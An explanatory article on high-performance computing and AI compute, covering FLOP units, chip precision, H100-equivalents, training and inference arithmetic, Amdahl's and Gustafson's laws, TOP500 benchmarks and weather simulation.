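# High-performance computing and aggregated computing power in AI research and governance

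## Computing power and how it is counted

High-performance computing (HPC) joins many processors into one machine that can work on a single problem too large for a desktop computer. For decades its main users were government laboratories, universities and engineering firms, which ran simulations of weather, aircraft and nuclear weapons. AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since become very large users, building their models on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call the computing power these chips provide "compute". Arguments over who should have compute, and whether governments can steer AI by controlling it, nearly always rest on numbers. Most of the calculations need only school arithmetic, but the units are unfamiliar to most people outside the field.

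### Operations and speed

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that have a fractional part, such as 3.7 × 0.25. "Floating-point" refers to how computers store such numbers, as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOPs measure an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance.

FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Multiplying a speed in FLOP/s by a time in seconds gives the total number of operations, in FLOP. A teraflop/s is 10^12 operations per second, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

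The notation is inconsistent. Chip makers write "teraFLOPS" for a speed, while many research papers write "FLOPs" for a total, and the two abbreviations differ only in the capitalization of the final "s". The size of the figure usually shows which is meant. A figure near 10^15 for a chip is a speed, and a figure near 10^26 for an AI model is the total used to produce it.

### Precision, and why one chip has several speeds

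Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. With 64 bits it can keep about 16 significant decimal digits, with 16 bits about three, and with 8 bits only one or two. A simulation that repeats millions of steps, each starting from the last one's result, often needs 64 bits because small rounding errors accumulate. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, because coarsely rounding each of their billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, does little harm to the network as a whole. Shorter numbers also need smaller multiplication circuits, so more fit on a chip, and there is less data to move around.

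The standard example is the H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA, the dominant designer of such chips, introduced in 2022. These are the speeds that NVIDIA publishes for its main version, on the circuits that multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the work in a neural network:

| Bits per number | Published peak, teraflop/s | Peak without sparsity, teraflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67 | 67 |
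| 16 | 1,979 | about 990 |
| 8 | 3,958 | 1,979 |

The last column differs from the one before it because of "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip zeros when half the entries in a matrix are zero. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as done, which doubles the figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, halves such numbers in its own estimates because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. The number 1,979 appears in both columns, once as the advertised 16-bit speed and once as the 8-bit speed a user can expect, so anyone copying it between sources can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The H100's peak for 64-bit work other than matrix multiplication is lower still, at 34 teraflop/s.

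Without sparsity, the same chip is about 30 times faster at 8-bit arithmetic than at 64-bit. Comparing an "exaflop" AI cluster with an exaflop scientific supercomputer, whose official ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, therefore requires knowing which precision the cluster's figure uses.

The gap between performance figures also keeps growing at lower precisions. In August 2026 OpenAI gave details of Jalapeño, its own chip for running models. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists the chip's peak as 3.4 petaflop/s at 8 bits and 13.4 at 4 bits, and the peak of a 2,048-chip system as 27 exaflop/s, which is the 4-bit figure. At 8 bits the same system reaches about 7 exaflop/s, and 4 bits may be too few for training. Precision also affects policy estimates. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that unrestricted exports of NVIDIA's H200 chip would shrink the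 American advantage over China in AI computing power to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on how many of the chips China wanted and how far developers adopted 4-bit numbers.

### Peak speed, sustained speed and utilisation

All of the speeds above are peak speeds. A peak speed is a calculation from the design: how many arithmetic circuits the chip has, times how many operations each can finish per second. Sustained speed is what the chip achieves on a real program over hours or weeks. Utilisation is sustained speed divided by peak speed. (Data-centre managers also use the word for the share of hours in which a chip has any work at all, which is a different thing. A chip can be busy all day at a fifth of its peak.)

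Most of the shortfall comes from moving data. The H100's memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or 3.35 trillion 8-bit numbers, while its arithmetic circuits can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. To keep those circuits busy, a program has to use each number it fetches in about 590 operations. Multiplying two large matrices comes close to that, because each number in one matrix is multiplied by many numbers in the other, but many other programs do not.

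Chips that work together also have to exchange results. As Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains, the links between them must be fast, or the chips spend much of their time during training waiting for data. They lose more time to broken parts and restarts.

### Training and inference

Training is the process that produces a model. To train a language model, software feeds it text and compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that follows. The software then works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, with the weights fixed.

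A rule of thumb gives the cost of both. Running a language model forwards takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass of training takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × (weights in use) × (tokens of training text).

Training a model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP if the model uses a trillion weights for each token. Processing the same number of tokens at inference would take a third as much. But inference continues for as long as people use the model, so for a popular product the total grows very large. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference on one side and research and development on the other. The research half includes experiment compute, the operations used to try out ideas, which a published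 figure for one model's training normally leaves out.

The two kinds of work are also limited by different parts of a chip. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, takes 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would serve that user no faster. Companies get around this by serving many users in one batch, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

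Training and inference have become harder to separate. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how companies train their best models. In this method, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts score. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it is part of training.

### The H100-equivalent

AI companies own many different chips, so a plain count of chips says little. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100s. The H100-equivalent (H100e) of a stock of chips is

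H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed of each ÷ 1.979 × 10^15,

where the last number is the H100's own 8-bit speed without sparsity. In the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, the example is Google's seventh-generation TPU, which can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so that a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The difference from counting chips is substantial. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that shipments of Google's TPUs by Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them to Google, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to some 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are faster. The world's whole stock had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported,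 and it has grown quickly since.

The unit's weakness is that it compares only peak speed and ignores how much memory a chip has, how fast that memory is and how well the chip exchanges data with other chips. IFP describes NVIDIA's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H200 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth against 3.35. The two chips are identical in H100-equivalents, but the H200 would be more than 40% faster for the 70-billion-weight model above.

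Counting in H100-equivalents produces much larger errors across chip generations. NVIDIA's GB300 has about two and a half times the 8-bit peak of an H100. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, measured both running the same model, DeepSeek R1. With each user receiving 45 tokens per second, the GB300 produced 8,703 tokens per second per chip and the H100 produced 739, a gap of nearly twelve times. With each user receiving 71 per second, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 GB300 vs H100* puts the gap at about 25 times. A count of H100-equivalents misses this gap, which comes partly from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100's matrix circuits do not support, and partly from the fast links that join 72 GB300s into one unit, where H100s come in groups of eight.

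Epoch AI has begun to publish a second measure, an index proposed by Li (2026) in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that accounts for memory and communication between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the test case behind it, in which an AI agent works through a long task with 262,000 tokens of history already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process at each request. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once. By that measure, the world's stock of AI chips grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit speed. The index does not account for how mature a chip's software is, and in a check on one real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output.

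*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* proposes a separate model of progress for each type of chip architecture instead of any single measure. Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy but defends operations per second as the most useful single number, because the purpose of the chips is to perform operations. That seems right for estimating training capacity, or for gauging scale to within a factor of two or three, but the number can be badly wrong as a guide to how many people or AI agents a stock of chips can serve.

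### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to train a model using 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips running at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, almost exactly that of an H100 at 16 bits.

- Peak speed of the cluster: 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP/s.
- Sustained speed: 40% of that, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
- Time: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

One such chip, at the same 40%, would need 250 billion seconds, which is about 7,900 years.

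The length of the run depends on the assumed utilisation and number format. At 30% utilisation it takes 39 days. If the company switches to 8-bit numbers and the chips double their speed, it takes between 14 and 15. The total stays at 10^26 FLOP, because each operation counts the same however many bits its numbers have. The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, came to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy the same cluster for nearly five months under the original assumptions. Meta's Prometheus was the largest data centre in May 2026, at about 760,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. At 8 bits and 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days if the whole site could work on one job that efficiently.

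### Three meanings of "compute"

The word "compute" can mean hardware (a number of chips or H100e), time on that hardware (a month's rental of 10,000 chips) or the operations done with it (10^26 FLOP), and policy arguments go wrong when they confuse these meanings. Export controls act on hardware, cloud contracts sell time, and the legal thresholds for AI models count operations. A limit on one is not a limit on the others. A company with 50,000 chips instead of 100,000 can still reach 10^26 FLOP, but it needs 58 days instead of 29. A company that stays below a limit on training operations may still own an enormous stock of chips and use it all for inference. Chip ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they run on. Hardware counts can mislead too. In 2026 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argued that China already had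 enough compute to build the most advanced AI, citing its share of 60% or more of the world's production of "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that such a figure includes the chips in cars and washing machines, which cannot train a model, and that China's stock of AI chips came to roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e.

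## What separates high-performance computing from desktop computing

In high-performance computing, many nodes (servers, each with its own processors and memory) work on a single problem and exchange intermediate results as they go. The chips in a country's cars and washing machines can together perform a vast number of operations per second, but nobody can set them all to work on one calculation. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, argued against the high-performance approach, which he described as linking many computers "in such a manner as to permit cooperative solution".

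Exchanging data between nodes is the hard part. A simulation of air flow, for example, might divide space into small cells and give each node a block of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 of them. The cells on the surface of a block depend on cells that other nodes hold, so the nodes must swap surface values before every time step. For one 64-bit quantity, such as pressure, the six faces of a block hold 6 million numbers, or 48 megabytes. If a step needs 100 operations per cell and the node sustains one teraflop/s, the arithmetic takes 0.1 seconds. A supercomputer network running at 200 gigabytes per second moves the 48 megabytes in a quarter of a millisecond, a negligible delay. Gigabit Ethernet, the usual connection on an office computer, needs almost 0.4 seconds, so the node spends four fifths of its time waiting. A home broadband line that uploads 20 megabits per second needs 19 seconds.

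The definition doesn't include a particular speed because any threshold goes out of date. In 1997, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico became the first machine to pass one teraflop/s on the standard supercomputer test, using more than 7,000 processors. A single good desktop processor now has a peak speed of about one teraflop/s.

### The parts of a large machine

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, since June 2026. Most of the LineShine figures below come from *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, co-founded the ranking. The desktop figures are typical values.

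| Part | LineShine | A desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 22,680, each with two 304-core processors | One processor with 8 to 24 cores |
| Memory per node | 64 GB at about 8 TB/s, plus 512 GB of slower memory | 16 to 64 GB at under 0.1 TB/s |
| Interconnect | 200 GB/s per node, 1.07 microseconds per hop | Ethernet or Wi-Fi, about 0.1 GB/s |
| Storage | About 10 TB/s, open to all nodes at once | One drive at a few GB/s |
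| Job scheduler | A queue that gives each job its own nodes | An operating system that runs everything at once |
| Checkpoints | Regular copies of a running job's state | The "save" command |

LineShine's nodes contain only general-purpose processors, with circuits for matrix arithmetic built into the cores, while the other machines that exceed one exaflop/s use accelerators. A node of Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has one processor of about 2 teraflop/s and four AMD accelerators of 53 teraflop/s each, so the accelerators supply 99% of the node's peak performance. El Capitan, which led the ranking before LineShine, has four AMD chips per node, each combining ordinary cores and an accelerator. The US government uses El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in The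 Express Tribune (2026).

An interconnect has a bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and a latency (how long the smallest message takes to arrive). LineShine's latency is 1.07 microseconds, long enough for a node at peak speed to do about 130 million operations. *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026), a materials simulation study, lists the same bandwidth of 200 gigabytes per second for each node of Aurora, the exaflop machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and half that for Frontier.

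Full-speed links between every pair of nodes would be very expensive, so designers save money on the long ones. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), a supercomputing engineer's account of the June conference where LineShine debuted, reconstructs the machine's network from a diagram that the chief designer showed. In that reconstruction, nodes within one frame can all exchange data at full speed, while the links between distant frames carry only about 13% of what the nodes could send. Programmers therefore try to place blocks that exchange data with each other in the same frame.

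The scheduler controls who uses which nodes and when. If a user asks for 2,000 nodes for six hours, the job waits in a queue until 2,000 are free at once. Meanwhile, the scheduler runs smaller jobs on nodes that would otherwise sit idle. Once a job starts, it normally has its nodes to itself, and system designers also try to stop the operating system from interrupting it. Nobody notices a brief interruption on a desktop, but on a large machine all the nodes wait for the slowest one before the next step. If each of 22,680 nodes is interrupted in one step out of 10,000, about 90% of all steps run late.

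Large machines break often, so programs save checkpoints, which are copies of their state, and restart from the last one after a failure. Suppose each node fails once in five years on average. With 22,680 nodes, something fails about every two hours, and without checkpoints a job that uses the whole machine would lose all its work each time. LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory, and Lockwood puts its storage bandwidth at 10 terabytes per second, so saving all of memory would take about 22 minutes. Programs save only what they cannot recompute. If that comes to one petabyte, a checkpoint takes 100 seconds. In 1974, the computer scientist John Young derived a rule of thumb that the best interval between checkpoints is the square root of 2 × the time to write a checkpoint × the average time between failures. Here it gives about 20 minutes, and the machine loses roughly a sixth of its time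 to writing checkpoints and redoing lost work.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

Almost every program contains some work that only one processor can do, such as reading the input or assembling the final answer. Let s be the share of the run time that this serial work takes when one processor does everything. The remaining share, 1 − s, splits evenly among N processors. If the run takes one unit of time on one processor, it takes s + (1 − s)/N on N of them, and so

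speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N).

This is Amdahl's law, although Amdahl's 1967 paper contains no equations. With a serial fraction s of 1% and N = 10,000 processors, the denominator is 0.01 + 0.000099 = 0.010099, and the speedup is about 99. For example, if a job takes 100 hours on one processor and one of those hours is serial, 10,000 processors cut the other 99 hours to about 36 seconds, but the serial part still takes an hour. Even a million processors would not bring the speedup to 100.

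Amdahl's own estimate of the serial share was much higher. He found that about 40% of the instructions in real computing work were "housekeeping", meaning data management, and that a special-purpose machine might halve this share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. This limited the speedup from parallel machines to five to seven times, and he concluded that designers should make single processors faster.

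Twenty-one years later, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia that seemed to contradict this. Three programs, for stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast as on one processor. Their serial shares were 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

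John Gustafson's explanation was that people with a bigger machine run bigger problems. An engineer with more processors uses a finer grid or more detailed physics and waits about as long as before. The parallel work grows with the machine, while serial work such as loading the program stays about the same. It therefore makes sense to start from a run on N processors that takes one unit of time, and to let s be the serial share of that run. A single processor doing the same job would need s for the serial part and N × (1 − s) for the rest, so

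speedup = s + N × (1 − s).

With s = 1% and N = 10,000, this comes to 9,900. A job that takes one hour on the large machine, including 36 seconds of serial work, would take one processor 9,900 hours, or more than 13 months.

| Processors | Amdahl, s = 1% | Gustafson, s = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9,900 |

The two columns are consistent because "1%" means different things in them. In Amdahl's formula it is a share of the time on one processor, and in Gustafson's it is a share of the time on N processors. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) showed that converting one share into the other makes the two formulas identical. In the 9,900-hour job, the serial 36 seconds are about one millionth of the single-processor time, and putting that share into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 9,900 again. Shi did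 the same conversion for the Sandia programs. Their 0.4% to 0.8% became 0.0004% to 0.0008%, and Amdahl's formula then reproduced the speedups of 1,016 to 1,020. The disagreement is therefore practical, about how much serial work real problems contain and whether those problems grow.

HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) notes that some users only want the same problem solved faster. Specialists call speedup at a fixed problem size strong scaling, and speedup on a problem that grows with the machine weak scaling. Weak scaling has limits. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many cells, which eight times as many processors can handle, but a finer grid usually also needs shorter time steps. If the steps are half as long, the run needs twice as many of them, and because each step starts from the previous one's result, the run takes twice as long however many processors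 there are.

Neither formula includes communication time, which tends to grow with the number of nodes. Simulations routinely add up one number from every node, which takes at least 15 rounds of messages on 22,680 nodes if the nodes combine results in pairs. Even so, large programs can run efficiently. *CerebroSim* (2026) is a simulation of 86 billion brain cells on LineShine. According to Dongarra's report, it reached 91% of ideal weak scaling and 94% of ideal strong scaling on 18,432 nodes. A drug-screening program reached 81% and 66%, respectively, on 20,480 nodes. Strong-scaling tests on such machines usually use a large group of nodes as the baseline because the problem would not fit on one, so the strong-scaling percentages are not comparable with Amdahl's speedup over a single processor.

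### Four hard cases

In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, built a machine called Condor out of 1,760 PlayStation 3 game consoles, 168 graphics processors and 84 ordinary servers. Sony sold the consoles cheaply and earned its money on games. The Air Force put Condor's speed at 500 teraflop/s. That must be its speed for 32-bit arithmetic, because the programmable part of each console's chip peaked at about 150 gigaflop/s at 32 bits and was more than ten times slower at 64 bits.

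Relative to its computing speed, each console had about as much network bandwidth as LineShine. Its gigabit Ethernet socket works out at a little under one byte per thousand 32-bit operations. Latency was much worse, at tens of microseconds or more, and each console had only 256 megabytes of main memory. Its block of a simulation would therefore be tiny, with more than ten times as much surface per cell as a LineShine node's block, and it would have to exchange more than ten times as much data for each cell. Condor was a high-performance computer for a narrow range of problems, those that divide into fairly separate pieces. The Air Force used it largely to process radar images.

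Folding@home simulates how proteins move, using spare time on volunteers' computers. When it turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, so many people joined that its combined speed passed one exaflop/s by its own estimate, at a time when the top machine on the TOP500 sustained 0.149. However, a protein simulation advances in steps of a few millionths of a billionth of a second, and a graphics card computes hundreds of these steps every second. Splitting one simulation among homes would require sending messages across the internet at every step, and each message would take longer than computing the step. Folding@home instead gave each computer its own short simulation, starting from a different shape of the protein. Servers collected the results hours or days later, combined them statistically and chose new starting shapes. The approach works well for questions a statistical model can answer,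 but it cannot produce one long continuous simulation.

High-throughput computing aims to finish as many independent jobs as possible in a month, whereas high-performance computing aims to finish one large job soon. Because the jobs are independent, a slow or broken computer delays only its own job. The best-known software for high-throughput computing is HTCondor, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison has developed since the 1980s. HTCondor was called Condor until 2012, but it is unrelated to the Air Force's Condor Cluster, which was built from PlayStation 3 consoles.

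Many workloads combine high-performance and high-throughput computing. The drug-screening program on LineShine sorted through 10 trillion candidate compounds, most of which could be evaluated independently, but used large physical simulations to keep its predictions accurate. Training a large AI model is high-performance computing in the strict sense, since thousands of chips must synchronize the model's weights at every step. Answering many users' separate questions is closer to high-throughput computing, although a single large model may still need several tightly linked chips.

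**Rented cloud servers.** The network between the servers matters, not who owns them. Microsoft's Eagle, a cluster of H100s in its Azure cloud, ranks seventh on the TOP500 list, with a sustained 561 petaflop/s. Its servers are joined by InfiniBand, a type of network made for supercomputers. A cluster at NHN Cloud, a South Korean provider, ranked twentieth in June 2026 and reached 88% of its peak. A customer who rents a thousand ordinary servers on a shared network gets something closer to Folding@home, though with much better connections. That setup can render a film frame by frame but would run the air-flow simulation badly.

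A powerful workstation with several graphics cards does parallel work on thousands of arithmetic circuits, and Amdahl's law applies inside it as much as between nodes. Scientists often develop a program on a workstation before moving it to a cluster. By the definition used here, a workstation is not a high-performance computer because it is one node. The practical difference is the size of problem it can hold. With 256 gigabytes of memory, it can store a system of about 179,000 equations in as many unknowns, using 64-bit numbers, and at one teraflop/s it solves the system in about an hour. LineShine's record run solved a system of 37.6 million equations. The boundary between the two has become less clear now that manufacturers sell racks of 72 accelerators that behave in many ways like one very large computer.

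### What the benchmarks measure

The TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a large system of equations in which every unknown appears in every equation. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations. LineShine solved 37,647,359 equations, which took 3.56 × 10^22 operations. Lockwood gives the run time as 16,181 seconds, or four and a half hours, which works out to the published score of 2.198 exaflop/s. The matrix filled more than 11 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory. A one-teraflop/s desktop would need over 1,100 years to do the arithmetic, and holding the matrix would take 177,000 desktops with 64 gigabytes of memory each.

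HPL consists mostly of multiplying large, dense matrices, which keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits busy. Dongarra and Heroux argued in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* (2013) that this had made it a poor guide to how well computers run scientific programs. When HPL became popular in the early 1990s, its rankings closely matched those that real programs would give, but by 2013 they no longer did. Their example was Titan at Oak Ridge, which topped the list in November 2012. Titan's graphics processors did all of the floating-point work in the HPL run, but scientists' programs, when first moved to Titan, typically ran on the ordinary processors and used the graphics processors only for selected parts. Dongarra was criticising a test that grew out of software he had helped to write.

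The alternative benchmark, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves a system of equations, each involving only a few neighbouring unknowns (usually 27), as in a simulation where each cell depends only on the cells next to it. The matrix is therefore nearly all zeros, and the program stores only the nonzero entries. For each one, it must fetch the entry (8 bytes) and its position (4 bytes) to do just one multiplication and one addition.

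Memory speed roughly predicts LineShine's score. A node's fast memory delivers about 8 terabytes per second, or 670 billion entries of 12 bytes, which allow 1.3 trillion operations per second. The node's peak is 120.6 trillion, so memory alone limits it to about 1.1% of peak. LineShine scored 22.0 petaflop/s, or 0.8% of its peak, so its arithmetic circuits spent nearly all of the test waiting for data.

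The third benchmark, HPL-MxP, was originally called HPL-AI. Under HPL-AI's *Rules*, the machine first factors the same kind of dense matrix as HPL does, but at low precision, which takes nearly all of the operations, and gets a rough solution. It then measures the solution's error in 64-bit arithmetic, uses the low-precision factors to compute a correction, and repeats until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes this method, called iterative refinement, and its numerical stability. Each round of correction takes far fewer operations than the factorization, because the number is proportional to n squared instead of n cubed.

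The table combines peak speeds and scores from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), for June 2026. HPL ranks are in brackets.

| Machine | HPL, exaflop/s | HPL, share of peak | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPCG, share of peak | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (1) | 2.198 | 80% | 22.0 | 0.80% | 7.9 |
| El Capitan (2) | 1.809 | 64% | 17.4 | 0.62% | 16.7 |
| Frontier (3) | 1.353 | 66% | 14.1 | 0.68% | 11.4 |
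| Aurora (4) | 1.012 | 51% | 5.6 | 0.28% | 11.6 |
| Fugaku (9) | 0.442 | 82% | 16.0 | 2.98% | 2.0 |

LineShine's 80% on HPL is high for a machine of its size. Lockwood attributes this to its lack of accelerators, since machines that have them lose time copying data between the accelerators and the ordinary processors. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that also has no accelerators, does slightly better. Fugaku is also an example of why the HPCG ranking differs so much from the HPL ranking. It has about a fifth of LineShine's peak but nearly three quarters of its HPCG score, because its processors have much more memory bandwidth for each operation they can perform.

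On HPL-MxP, LineShine came fourth, behind three American machines that it beats on HPL. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes this to a "CPU-only design without dedicated low-precision accelerators". LineShine's processors are four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so its HPL-MxP score could not go much beyond four times its HPL score, and it reached 3.6 times. El Capitan's chips are eight times as fast at 16-bit matrix arithmetic as at 64-bit, according to AMD's specifications, and its HPL-MxP score was 9.2 times its HPL score. The ratio exceeded eight because HPL used a smaller share of the chips' peak speed than HPL-MxP did.

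HPL-MxP also has a weakness, which Lockwood points out in *HPL-MxP*. It rewards any machine with a large gap between its low-precision and high-precision speeds, even though the problem and the accuracy of the answer stay the same. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the score. After some entrants began to use 8-bit arithmetic around November 2025, the organisers changed the rules to require at least 16 bits. The CHIE-4 cluster of SoftBank, a Japanese technology company, uses NVIDIA's AI chips. Its HPL-MxP score is 24 times its HPL score, and it ranks seventh on HPL-MxP and 21st on HPL.

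LineShine is therefore the fastest listed machine for 64-bit simulation, including simulation limited by memory speed, but not the fastest for AI. Technology and policy experts told Reuters the same in June. Sources disagree on how far its design neglects AI. Lockwood writes that it has no 8-bit support, while Dongarra describes it as a machine for both simulation and AI, and his report lists 40 exaops per second of 8-bit integer operations for the whole machine. Even if his figure is right, those operations would not count toward an HPL-MxP score, because the benchmark's rules now exclude 8-bit arithmetic.

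### The TOP500 in November 2026

The 68th edition of the TOP500 list appeared on 16 November 2026, with the same ten leading machines as in June: LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora, Germany's JUPITER Booster, the Italian energy company Eni's HPC7, Eagle, Eni's HPC6, Fugaku and Switzerland's Alps. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. The largest of them, South Korea's Hanggang, entered at number 12. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the 500 machines together sustained 19.57 exaflop/s, 4.4% more than in June, and the slowest reached 2.86 petaflop/s. The United States had 163 systems and China 18, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

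Those national totals are unreliable because owners choose whether to submit a result. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a simulation of reactor steel that ran on four supercomputers, gives the 64-bit peaks of two Chinese machines, Tianhe-3 and the New Sunway, as 1.6 and 1.5 exaflop/s. Both peaks exceed that of JUPITER Booster, which ranks fifth, but neither machine is in the top ten. James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's computing centre argued at the June conference that the list had in effect served American officials as a guide to which Chinese centres to sanction, which would be a good reason to stay off it. Some centres stay off it for other reasons. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among those that refuse to take part.

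The larger gap is in AI. Eagle, the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a large AI company, has about 14,400 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had more than 50 times as much computing power in May 2026. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives a combined 2.1 million H100-equivalents for the two biggest sites in Epoch AI's November data, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene.

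Such companies have little to gain from an entry. A full HPL run would take an entire cluster away from paying work for hours, after days of tuning, and would measure 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. LineShine's run used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity. The AI boom also affects the list indirectly. ITPro links the low number of newcomers to large cloud companies buying up the memory and other parts that new supercomputers need. TOP500 does not see the low number as a sign that technology is slowing down.

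A rough calculation suggests how much computing power the November list leaves out. Eagle sustains about 39 teraflop/s per H100 on HPL. At that rate, the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 would have reached about 585 exaflop/s, 30 times the list's total. The true figure is lower, perhaps by a lot, because many AI chips, including Google's TPUs, are poor at 64-bit arithmetic or cannot do it in hardware.

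## The scientific and commercial problems that need large machines

A calculation needs a large machine if its data don't fit in a smaller machine's memory, it takes too many steps, the answer has to arrive by a deadline, or users want to run it many times with small variations. Weather forecasting has all of these problems. A detailed global model fills terabytes of memory and simulates the weather a few seconds at a time, the forecast has to be finished before the weather it predicts, and forecasters run dozens of versions from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge.

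Tsunami warnings have deadlines much shorter than a day. A team led from the University of Texas at Austin has built a warning method for the Cascadia fault zone, off the Pacific coast of North America. The team did the heavy simulation in advance, so only a much smaller calculation remains when an earthquake strikes. According to UT Austin (2025), the team ran a simulation with 55.5 trillion unknowns on 43,520 of El Capitan's accelerators, and the method can then solve for a billion quantities in 0.2 seconds.

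### How a weather simulation works

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as pressure, temperature, humidity and wind. The laws of physics determine how fast these numbers change, given the values in the cell and in the cells around it. The program uses these rates to calculate the values a few seconds later, then repeats the calculation from the new values.

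The program cuts the map into blocks and gives each processor one block and all the air above it. Programmers rarely cut the air into layers as well, because sunlight, heat radiation and rising air link every layer in a column, so splitting a column would require constant messages between processors (Xue, Droegemeier and Weber, 2008, *Numerical Prediction of High-Impact Local Weather*).

Each processor also stores a copy of the outermost columns of the neighbouring blocks, which Xue and colleagues call a "fake zone". After each step, the processors refresh these copies by exchanging their new edge values. The messages are small, so latency usually delays them more than bandwidth does. One remedy is a wider fake zone. With five columns instead of one, a processor can take five short steps before it needs fresh data, but it repeats some of its neighbour's arithmetic.

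The grid spacing limits how long each time step can be. If a wave or gust crosses more than about one cell in a single step, errors grow until the results are nonsense. This limit is called the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition. Sound is the fastest signal in air, at about 340 metres per second, so a model with one-kilometre cells needs steps of less than three seconds if it uses the same step for every process. Many models save work by calculating sound waves in short steps and slower processes in longer ones.

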